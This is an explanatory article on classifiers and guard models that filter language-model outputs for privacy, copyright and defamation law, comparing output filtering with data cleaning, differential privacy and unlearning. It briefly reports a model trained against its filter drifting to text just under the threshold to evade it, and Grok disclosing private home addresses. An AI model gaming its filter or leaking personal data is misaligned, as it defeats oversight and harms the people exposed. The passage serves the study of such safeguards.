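# Classifiers that filter language model outputs for legal compliance, and how far they can be trusted

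## What an output filter does and which laws it serves

An output filter is a program that inspects a language model's text before the user sees it and lets the text pass, blocks it or changes it. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a token), and nothing in that procedure checks whether the result is lawful. The model can output a stranger's home address, a page of somebody's novel or a false accusation. Companies that offer such models to the public therefore often filter the output with a second, simpler program. Engineers also call this program a guardrail, though that term is slightly broader. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any algorithm that takes in a model's input or output and determines whether and how to intervene.

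Some people regard output filters as the practical way to comply with the law, while others argue that the problem lies in the training data or the model and has to be fixed there. Critics of filters add that many are themselves trained classifiers, which are known to make errors, to be opaque and to be poorly tested.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a 300-word speech to mark the retirement of a music teacher, Marta Lindqvist. The service's input check finds nothing wrong with the prompt, and the model writes the speech. Without being asked to, it includes Lindqvist's street and house number in the second paragraph and ends with a 28-word verse copied word for word, without credit, from a pop song still in copyright.

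In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, a set of classifiers checks both the prompt and the answer, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Classifiers are models trained on labelled examples to put a text into a category, usually by giving it a score. The categories include personal data and "protected material" such as lyrics, articles and recipes. A prompt that fails the check produces an error. An answer that fails normally doesn't reach the user, and the application receives a code showing that the answer was filtered. But if the filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error message in a separate data field. A company that relies on the filter for legal compliance has to write its own code to look for that message.

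Some chatbots also act as agents, calling other programs such as a web search. Microsoft offers two further checks for agents in preview, one on the request that the agent sends to a tool and one on what the tool returns. If Lindqvist's address came from a search, the second check could stop it before the model wrote its answer. A filter configuration assigned to an agent completely overrides the one on the underlying model, so a check set only on the model does not apply to the agent.

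### Three kinds of filter and what each can do

A matching filter compares text with a stored list or index and is not trained on examples. It suits copied text such as a verse of a song. Microsoft describes its protected-material detector as a check against a database of known works, and its rules flag more than 11 words of a song's lyrics or more than 200 characters of a news article. Elsewhere, Microsoft lists the same detector among its binary classifiers, so customers cannot always tell which kind of filter they are using. A matching filter can find only what is in its index, and Microsoft's index of program code, for example, stops at April 6, 2023.

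Developers train a small classifier on thousands of texts that people have labelled as acceptable or not, adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that the classifier is never given the written policy behind the labels and has to infer the rule from the examples. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but changing the rule means training them again.

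A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or answers under a written content policy. OpenAI's version reads the policy and the text and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so an operator can change the rules by editing the policy. It takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. In some areas, OpenAI uses small classifiers tuned to miss very little to pick out the texts that need attention, and a reasoning model then reviews those texts. A general-purpose model can do the same job as a guard model. In July 2024 the developers of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for British government information, recorded in *Output guardrails* (2024) that they would check each answer with a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hostile testing had exposed problems that they did not believe better prompts could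 solve.

What an operator can do with a flagged answer depends on what the filter returns. A matching filter can identify the copied words and often their source, so the operator can cut the passage or add a notice. Microsoft advises developers to display the link to the original when they let matching code through. A classifier that gives one score for the whole answer doesn't show which words caused the problem, so the operator can only block the answer, send it to a person or ask the model for another. Detectors that mark individual words let the operator redact them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can replace a name with a tag such as NAME-1 and leave the rest of the text unchanged. A guard model identifies the broken rule, which helps a human reviewer and can also go into a new prompt. Dong and colleagues describe Guardrails AI, a toolkit that writes a corrective prompt when a check fails,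 has the model try again and checks the new answer.

Blocking the retirement speech would discard 300 words to remove about 35. Redaction works well for the address but leaves a gap where the verse was. A second attempt may produce a clean speech, but it requires another run and adds another chance of error. An attribution notice would help a programmer using code whose licence requires credit, but naming the songwriter does little for a verse that the service had no permission to print. Human review suits a newsroom, where an editor reads the draft anyway, but is too slow for a live chat.

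### Filtering text that is still being written

Most chatbots display an answer as the model produces it, and text cannot be withdrawn once the user has seen it. This complicates even exact matching. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) gives the example of a rule against the whole word "cat", which matches when the text so far ends in "cat" but no longer matches if the next letter is an "s". Frost's program uses only the text that has arrived, so it holds back the piece that completes a forbidden pattern even if the next letter would have cleared it. The method is exact only for a narrow list of fixed patterns.

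Operators can ensure that text is scanned before users see it if they accept a delay. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the Bedrock service by default holds back each chunk until the scan is complete. In the alternative mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, but cannot mask personal data. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar choice, with a guarantee that in the faster mode the warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, which is more than half the length of the Lindqvist speech. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the words of a Beatles song, and the flag for protected material arrives after the first words have been sent. Material flagged so late may also fall outside the company's Customer Copyright Commitment, its promise to defend customers against copyright claims.

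Trained filters also have trouble judging unfinished sentences, because half a sentence often means very little. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that checks on the whole answer come too late and checks on every token misfire, so they check at the end of each sentence. Every check is another chance to flag something harmless. On their own test set, the standard version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers at some point; on four older test sets, it wrongly flagged between 5% and 20%. Their sentence-level filter caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones, though they had trained it on data built in the same way as one of the five test sets.

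These tests concern harmful content such as violence, which tends to be recognizable in the first sentence or two. The filter in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) therefore interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way in. A retirement speech that discloses a home address gives no such warning, because it is harmless until the house number appears.

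### Counting the errors

Suppose the company runs its filter over 1,000 past answers that its lawyers have sorted by hand, and 20 of those answers break the law. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating answers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lawful answers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All answers | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating texts that the filter catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of lawful texts that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are real violations, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four flags are mistakes, even though the first two figures look good, because lawful texts far outnumber violating ones. If only one text in a thousand were a violation and the first two rates stayed the same, precision would fall below 2%.

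All of these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter acts. At a higher threshold, the same filter might flag 17 answers, 12 of them violations, which would raise precision to 71% and lower recall to 60%. Vendors base the threshold on different things. Microsoft uses the severity of the content, and its default filter acts on violent, hateful, sexual or self-harm content of medium severity and above, according to *Configure content filters*. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a setting based on the classifier's confidence, where a high-strength filter blocks content even when that confidence is low. AWS also lets customers run a filter in a mode that only records what it would have done, so a company could fill in a table like the one above before the filter affects users.

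The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. The GOV.UK Chat developers worried mainly about false positives, which would severely impair the service, and accepted some missed violations because the pilot was closed to the public. A company facing lawsuits over each leaked address might accept more false positives in order to miss fewer leaks.

Calibration is the match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated filter scores at 0.8, about eight in ten are violations. If only three in ten are, the score can still be used to rank answers, but it is wrong as a probability. Good calibration lets an operator identify doubtful cases and refer them for a further check. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the filter's error fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it referred the half of cases where it was least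 confident, though a person or a slower model then has to judge that half.

### How the address and the verse got into the model

A language model can reproduce an address such as Lindqvist's from its training, although nobody at the company saved it in a file for the chatbot to consult. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The weights mostly encode general patterns of language, but they encode some passages so closely that the model can reproduce them exactly or nearly so, which is called memorisation. Earlier research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found more memorisation in larger models and for passages that recur in the training data, as a well-known chorus does on lyrics sites, but researchers have also recovered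 rare and sensitive passages. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) points out that training text gathered from the web contains people's addresses.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights contain a copy of a text, from extraction, where the model reproduces that text in its output. An output filter can stop the text from reaching the user, but it doesn't remove the copy from the weights. Researchers usually infer memorisation from a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches may be stock phrases or echoes of the prompt. By that standard, the 28-word verse is too short to be evidence of memorisation, but it is still well over Microsoft's 11-word limit for lyrics. The thresholds differ because researchers want evidence about the model, while the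 filter's operator wants to avoid showing song lyrics to users.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested how often chatbots reproduce existing text when nobody is trying to make them do so. It compared their answers to ordinary writing tasks with a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web. On average, 8% to 15% of the text consisted of strings of 50 characters or more that were already online. Many of these strings were idioms, and people given the same tasks also produced some, though generally fewer. Longer matches were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. At that last rate, a chatbot giving a million answers a day would still produce about 100 with a 1,000-character match.

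Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, could check outputs against the real training data because they used three open models whose makers have published it. The models reproduced far less training text when prompted with everyday sentences than with prompts designed to extract it. In three of four comparisons, they reproduced about as much or more with no prompt as with the designed prompts, but the unprompted text was mostly licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data. These were base models without chat training, so the rates may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. Both studies found a small but nonzero amount of long copying in ordinary use.

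A model can also output an address it hasn't memorised. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré reported in December 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok gave out private addresses with hardly any prompting. It gave the correct current home address for at least 10 of the 33 private individuals in the test. Sherman (2026) repeats this count in *Dear Chatbots*, an article on data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell such details. Grok may have found the addresses online.

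### The legal duties

Whether the address or the verse breaks the law depends partly on facts that appear nowhere in the speech.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, which lets them require a company to delete their personal data on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent. Exceptions include freedom of expression. Lindqvist may have made such a request, or she may teach from home and advertise the address herself, but the wording of the speech is the same in both cases.

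The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and its right to rectification lets people have errors corrected. If Lindqvist moved last spring, the address is wrong, but only someone who knows about the move can tell.

Copyright restricts copying protected works without permission, unless protection has expired or an exception applies, such as quotation or, in the United States, fair use. Microsoft's rules for its own detector allow material in the public domain, a status that depends on a song's history. Courts may also consider whether the copy could replace buying the original, which Cooper calls market substitution. Filtering outputs might not be enough to comply with copyright law, because a German court has held that text memorised inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal when *Extracting books from production language models*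 (2026) appeared.

Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation. The sentence "She was convicted of fraud" is lawful when it refers to a music teacher who was convicted, but may be libelous when it refers to another music teacher with the same name who was not.

Many countries prohibit some content outright, but what they prohibit varies. Germany bans the public use of Nazi slogans and symbols but exempts teaching, research, art and reporting, so a history lesson may lawfully include a slogan that could be criminal on a leaflet.

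Guard models inherit these conditions from their policies. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) covers "unauthorized" disclosure of personal details and the reproduction of creative works without the copyright holder's explicit permission. It places defamation under "unethical acts", next to insults and stereotypes, and does not mention whether the statement is true. The model has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context, and the operator can treat such content as safe or unsafe. Neither the policy nor the labels contain information about who gave permission for what. An operator that holds a licence for the song, or a request for erasure from Lindqvist, has to supply that information separately, for instance through a blocklist of names or passages that the filter must not let through.

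## The view that a separate classifier is the practical way to comply

People who favour output filters argue that a filter is quicker to change than a language model and that more companies are able to change one. When someone asks for their data to be erased, a company can add that person's name to a blocklist the same day. Retraining the model without the data takes months, and unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, has its own limits. Most companies that run a chatbot can do neither, because someone else owns the model.

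### What a separate filter makes possible

Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, find it attractive to divide the work between a model and a filter because the model can stay broadly capable while "the filter can be updated as policies change". OpenAI reports the same advantage with its internal guard model, Safety Reasoner, which lets the company change policies in a running product "in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier". OpenAI often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A company worried about privacy law could do the same, blocking every street address at first and loosening the rule once its lawyers have read the logs.

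How long a change takes depends on the filter. Editing a list or a written policy takes minutes. A small classifier needs new labelled examples, though perhaps not many. Google, whose developer guidance strongly recommends safety classifiers, describes one trained on only 200 examples, which reached an F1 score of 0.80. (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.) *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) generates the examples by machine from a description of the task and has several models debate whether each label is right. Small models trained on these examples did better on custom policies than commercial language models and ready-made guard models.

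However, *SingGuard* (2026) warns that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a guard model will adapt its judgments. When *DynaGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, on rules written by users, it scored an F1 of only 0.13. Newer models do better but still lose accuracy on tests other than their own. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model to follow policies of up to 100 rules. It was right in 89% of cases on their own test and 72% on DynaGuard's. An operator can change a rule in an hour but then has to test whether the filter follows it.

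Separate filters also suit companies whose obligations vary by country or customer. The platform in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request set its own list of forbidden categories and its own threshold, without retraining or restarting the model. Its developers intended this for businesses that face "heterogeneous regulatory and cultural standards". For example, a German discussion forum and a German history publisher could share one language model, with a filter that applies a strict rule on Nazi slogans to the forum and exempts the publisher's teaching material.

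A component with one narrow job is easier to test than a model that will write about anything. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding assistants. Its only setting is a written policy file, and it returns each verdict in a fixed format that gives a decision and the categories that apply. A team can version the file, log which version produced each verdict and run the same test cases before every release. If a new version blocks too much, the team can restore the previous one. The effects of changing the language model's weights are harder to contain, since training that suppresses home addresses may also affect how the model writes about geography.

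Operators who rent a model cannot change its weights, but they can check its output. They don't have to build the checker themselves, because anyone may download a guard model such as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, which has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip.

### GOV.UK Chat, a documented choice

In *Output guardrails*, the developers of GOV.UK Chat explain why they took this route. They considered three options. They could call a language model separately for each rule, which would be transparent and flexible but slow and expensive, and might exceed the supplier's usage limits. They could check all the rules with one prompt in a single call, but such a complex prompt might fail and its verdicts might be harder to understand. Or they could fine-tune a model (train an existing one further) on synthetic questions and answers, which promised accuracy but required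 a large training set and repeated training.

The team chose the single call because it had done well in tests, saved time and tokens, and could be finished before the pilot began. They also recorded that without a fine-tuned model they would have no evidence on whether one worked better, and that they had yet to investigate how the order and ranking of the rules mattered. Their record is good evidence that a filter was practical for a team with a deadline, but weak evidence that this filter was the most accurate one available.

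*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, still describes the output check as another call to a language model. The model returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules the answer broke. The rules cover personal data and advice on anything illegal. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), legal advisers and hostile testers helped develop the checks, and the service is opening to all users of the GOV.UK app.

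The output check is one layer among several. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, explains that the team first removes documents that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable, which leaves the model about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages to draw on. Simple pattern matching then rejects questions that contain a phone number, an email address or a card number. Finally, the language model checks the answer, and users see it only if it passes. Each layer can be imperfect as long as the layers don't all fail on the same text.

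### How much still gets through

Suppose that a model breaks the law in 0.1% of its answers and that the filter misses 5% of violations. The share of answers that break the law and still reach the user is:

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 0.005%

In a million answers, the model produces 1,000 violations and the filter lets 50 through. To get the same result without a filter, the developers would have to make the model 20 times less likely to break the law. This is the engineering argument for adding a filter to a model, and it is why even a mediocre filter can be worth having.

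The calculation assumes independence: the filter must be no more likely to miss the violations that this model commits than violations in general. The 5% usually comes from a test set, and the test set may contain a different mix. Say it has 900 easy violations and 100 hard ones, and the filter misses 10 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones. That makes 50 misses in 1,000, or 5%. But if the model's training has already taught it to avoid the easy violations, it will commit only hard ones, and the filter misses 40% of those:

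0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

Now 400 violations per million answers reach users, eight times as many as before, although the filter and its test score haven't changed. If the filter were also unavailable for 1% of answers and the service sent those out unchecked, as Azure does by default, about 10 more violations per million answers would reach users.

Models will probably fail on the same cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. The overlap was greater between accurate models and between models from the same company. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from checking for personal data, but the finding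 raises a concern about GOV.UK Chat, whose October 2025 record lists a single language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for both writing the answers and checking them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that shared mistakes may go unnoticed because nothing is flagged when two models agree, and a shared mistake looks the same as a correct answer.

Using a different type of model for the check helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifier-like models with ordinary language models at grading essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. In the cases where one of the classifier-like models, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its error 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. Passing the cases Jev was unsure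 about to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model.

Developers can make the problem worse by training the model against its own filter. As Ball and Haupt point out, a model that learns to avoid being blocked tends to produce text just under the filter's threshold, where the filter makes most of its mistakes, both passing harmful text and blocking acceptable text. They propose rewarding the model for staying away from the threshold, so that its answers are either clearly acceptable or easy to block. In their tests on one 7-billion-parameter model, the average harmfulness score of text that passed the filter fell from 0.19 to 0.04 with no loss of helpfulness.

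Some combinations make errors that are closer to independent. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested filters for hostile prompts and found that a classifier based on word frequencies shared only 23% of its errors with a small neural network, at least on familiar data. A matching filter has even less in common with a language model, because the gaps in its index are largely unrelated to what the model has memorised.

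To get the true figure, an operator has to measure the filter on the model's own violations. If 0.1% of answers are violations, people would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100, so companies understandably use test sets instead.

### Steering the text instead of blocking it

A classifier's score can also influence what the model writes. In rejection sampling, the service has the model try again until an answer passes. In reranking, the model writes several answers and the service shows the one with the best score. The score can trigger an addition as well, such as a notice that details about a named person may be out of date.

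Rejection adds little computation when nearly all answers are lawful. If the filter flags 5% of answers, and each new attempt has the same chance of passing, the model needs about 1.05 attempts per answer on average. Reranking four candidates always requires generating four answers. Rejection takes a lot of computation only when acceptable text is rare, which is one reason researchers looked for a way to apply the classifier earlier, while the model is choosing its next token.

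This is classifier-guided decoding. It follows a formula that Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, derive from Bayes' rule, here with "lawful" as the desired property:

p(next token | text, lawful) ∝ p(next token | text) × p(lawful | text with that token)

The first factor on the right is the language model's ordinary prediction. The second is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will be lawful if this token comes next. Their product is the probability that the model picks the token and ends up with a lawful text. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

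Suppose the retirement speech has reached "For thirty years, her pupils have come to" and there are three candidates for the next token. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Estimated chance of a lawful text | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.60 | 1.00 |

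"Her" probably leads to "her music room", and "14" is Lindqvist's house number. "A" is harmless alone but could lead to "a house on" and the street name, so its estimate is middling. The total of 0.60 is the classifier's estimate of the chance that the speech would be lawful without steering. An operator using rejection sampling from this point would expect to discard four speeches in ten. Steering avoids that waste but still leaves a 5% chance of choosing the house number, and a classifier that failed to recognise an address would not steer away from it.

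Yang and Klein trained the classifier to look ahead by cutting each labelled text into all its possible beginnings and giving each one the label of the finished text. Their program, FUDGE, scores only the 200 most likely tokens at each step to save computing time. It needs the language model's token probabilities but no access to the weights. In one test, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had to complete a couplet with the right metre and rhyme. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of attempts, against 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for GPT-2 alone. Yang and Klein say the method cannot guarantee the desired property. A stronger approach is possible for rules that a program can check word by word. With a blocklist of names, for example, the service can forbid any token that would complete a listed name.

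Two other systems from the same period, GeDi and DExperts, took the steering signal from different sources. GeDi's classifiers were language models trained to write text in a particular category. DExperts combined the main model with an "expert" model for desirable text and an "anti-expert" for undesirable text. Researchers used methods of this kind mainly to reduce toxic language, and all three systems are now of historical interest.

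Their successors are still mostly in research. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) covers recent versions that make toxic tokens less likely or keep image descriptions closer to what the image shows. The method in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) builds on the expert idea. A small safety-trained model makes its own prediction for each token and influences the main model only where the two disagree strongly, so most of the text stays as the main model would have written it.

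Commercial services more often let the model choose tokens as usual and replace a failed answer with a refusal. If they want a better answer, they can send the guard model's explanation back to the chat model, as in *DynaGuard*. This is usually enough for legal compliance because the great majority of answers need no correction, whereas guided decoding adds computation for every token of every answer.

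### Is the filter really simpler?

People who make the practical case often describe the filter as a second, simpler program. That is accurate for a classifier based on word frequencies, which runs on an ordinary processor. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, the cheapest fine-tuned neural filter cost 45 times as much per request as such a classifier, and a filter based on a 2-billion-parameter language model cost 80 times as much. On familiar data, another of their inexpensive classifiers came within one percentage point of the larger filter's F1 score. But on prompts from unfamiliar sources, the inexpensive classifiers confidently labeled 72% of attacks harmless, so the system never passed those cases to the more expensive filter.

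A common compromise uses a small language model to turn the text into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and a very simple classifier to classify it. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which checks prompts, the whole process typically took 41 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the embedding. One request in a hundred took more than 325 milliseconds, a delay that users of a live service notice.

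*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 23 filters, including guard models and general-purpose language models, on the same 1,300 answers, 1,000 of them harmful. None of the researchers works for a company that sells filters. The table gives some of the results, with costs calculated for filters that handle one answer at a time.

| Filter | Parameters | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Delay | Cost per 1,000 answers |
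|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 s | $0.03 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.6 billion | 92.8% | 0.7% | 0.05 s | $0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 8 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 21 billion | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 s | $0.10 |
| Ministral (general-purpose) | 3 billion | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose) | undisclosed | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |

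A larger model is not always a better filter. The small Qwen3Guard caught more harmful content than gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 35 times as many parameters, and the large Qwen3Guard matched GPT-5.2 at about a tenth of the cost and delay. These figures support the view that a specialised filter is affordable. They are weaker evidence about legal compliance, because the test measured harmful content such as instructions for violence or stalking, which is a different target from an answer that merely contains somebody's address.

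With only 300 harmless answers in the test, a measured false-positive rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, a filter checking a million answers would wrongly flag about 13,000 lawful ones while catching fewer than 1,000 violations.

The acceptable delay depends on the service. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) requires 90% of checks to take less than 100 milliseconds, so that users won't notice them, and its filter typically takes 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network time. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) argues that when a guard model runs alongside the main model, the guard's absolute speed matters less than whether it keeps pace with the main model's tokens.

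Serving costs vary just as widely. At OpenAI, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing power in some recent launches. *PGuard* (2026) estimates that adding a second large guard model can multiply the cost of serving answers by 2.7, while a guard built into the main model adds only 3.6%. In a test on ordinary requests, the built-in guard flagged 0.215% of answers, and only those needed a further check by an outside model. But a company that rents its language model cannot build a guard into it, so the cheaper design lacks one of the main attractions of a separate filter.

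One drawback of using a language model as the filter is that it is slower, particularly if it has to explain its verdicts. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a guard model that reasoned before each verdict took about 10 seconds, compared with 68 milliseconds for one that returned only a label, and it was less accurate at classifying answers. *RealGuard* (2026) offers a compromise that takes 218 to 245 milliseconds, in which the model reasons internally and produces a readable explanation on request.

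Operators who use a language model as the filter also lose the adjustable threshold. The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested returned a verdict and an explanation but no probability, so an operator could not make them stricter by changing a threshold. Operators usually reword the prompt instead, but the effects are hard to predict. When Waibl and colleagues replaced a one-line instruction with a longer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 10 percentage points more accurate at checking prompts and GPT-5.2 became 8 points less accurate. A language model may also fail to give a usable verdict, as the smaller gpt-oss model did for about 7% of the answers in their test. An operator who wants to keep versions of such a filter has to record the exact prompt and model, and test again whenever the supplier changes the model.

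The filter may also become harder for outsiders to inspect. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* explains that the team decided to publish only part of its code because tests had shown that access to the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. The prompts contain the output check's rules, so the public cannot read the exact wording that determines which answers the service withholds.

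## The view that compliance has to be achieved in the training data and the model

A filter can keep a person's address off a user's screen, but the address stays in the model's weights. People who want compliance built into the data and the model see this as the central weakness of filtering. A filter also protects only the service that runs it. If the company builds a second product on the same model, or sells access to another firm, each new service needs its own filter and its own copy of the blocklist. If the company publishes the weights, or somebody steals them, anyone who has them can run the model without a filter. The company can publish a guard model with the weights, but it cannot make anyone use it.

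The objection to filtering is legal as well as practical. The right to erasure covers personal data that a company holds, even if it never shows them to anyone, and copyright restricts copying as well as display. If the weights contain personal data or a copy of a song, filtering the output does not remove the breach. The French data protection regulator ranks retraining above filtering, and German courts have already ruled on copies in the weights.

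*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims that people often confuse: removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely regardless of what the weights contain. Output filters are a form of suppression, and so are most of the methods that researchers call unlearning in language models.

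### Cleaning the data before training

A model cannot memorise a song that was not in its training data. If a developer trained only on text that is out of copyright, openly licensed or paid for, nobody could extract an unlicensed song from the weights, even after stealing them.

The difficulty is knowing what the training data contain. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that buys a licence for Reddit posts. Some of those posts will copy protected text, and the company has almost no way to trace the source of every passage. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with images. CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had photographed him at Disney World and licensed their snapshots.

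Licences do even less for privacy, since an openly licensed web page can still contain somebody's address. Developers can delete addresses from the data before training, but at this scale they need machine-learning classifiers to find them, and these classifiers, like those that filter outputs, miss things.

Training on openly licensed text reduces copying, but the resulting models are less capable. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) gave models the openings of protected passages and checked whether they continued them nearly word for word. Six models trained on openly licensed text never did. Two OLMo-2 models, whose training data are public but not all openly licensed, did so on up to 2 of 50 passages for one model and up to 6 for the other. The largest openly licensed model to pass had 7 billion parameters, and Vijayavallabh does not know where a frontier-quality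 model of this kind would come from.

Removing duplicates is a milder measure. The developer keeps only one copy of the song, which helps because models memorise repeated passages more readily. The model loses little, since it still trains on everything once. But an address that appears on a single page has no duplicates to remove, and researchers have extracted rare passages too. Software that looks for identical text will also miss a chorus that one site prints with different line breaks.

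### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Let T be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by at most one record. In the version that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, set out, T is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every model p that it could produce:

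e^(−ε) × Pr[T(D′) = p] ≤ Pr[T(D) = p] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) = p]

Suppose D includes a page with Lindqvist's address and D′ does not. Suppose also that a model trained on D′ would guess the address correctly once in a million attempts. With ε = 1, training on the page can raise that to at most 2.7 in a million. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%, which is a much weaker guarantee.

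The guarantee applies to one record. If ten pages give the address, we have to apply the inequality ten times, and even with ε = 1 the limit rises to e^10 in a million, or about 22,000 in a million. A developer can treat all the pages about one person as a single record, but has to find them first.

Developers achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training. The model then learns very little from any single page, which protects Lindqvist but also keeps the model from learning lawful facts that appear on only one page. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method limits the influence of the data in advance and does not delete anything on request. Some researchers argue that deletion is then unnecessary, because the model reveals so little about anyone. That argument answers a complaint about disclosure better than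 it answers the objection of someone who never agreed to the use of her data.

### Retraining and unlearning

The sure way to remove a page from a model is to delete it from the dataset and retrain from scratch. Researchers call this the gold standard, and Xu and colleagues use it to define exact unlearning, in which the altered weights must follow the same probability distribution as weights trained without the page. Bogen and colleagues describe the cost as often prohibitive for today's models, because the developer throws away all the earlier training. Thousands of people may ask for erasure, and California's privacy law generally gives a business 45 days to respond, extendable once to 90. The developer could collect requests and retrain periodically, but would still have to pay for each run.

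A variant that requires less computation divides the data into parts and arranges the training so that only the training on the part containing the page has to be redone. It gives the same guarantee as full retraining, but the developer must set it up before training begins, and it still requires a great deal of computation for a large language model.

Even a perfectly retrained model may need a filter. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted phone number. A model trained on many other phone numbers can produce the deleted one by combining what it learned from them. If a user supplies a person's age and address, the model may also infer her health from what it learned about similar people. Removing more data would make such outputs rarer, but it is not obvious how much to remove. To be sure that a model never produces Spiderman, a developer might have to remove comic books, spiders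 and the colours red and blue from the training data.

However, a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so a company that erases Lindqvist from its model and then puts her on a blocklist is storing her name again to keep it out of the outputs.

Unlearning, in the narrower sense, changes the finished model by training it further. The developer prepares a forget set, which contains the material to suppress, and a retain set, which contains material that the model should still handle as before. The training then minimises a weighted sum:

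total loss = λ_f × forget loss + λ_r × retain loss

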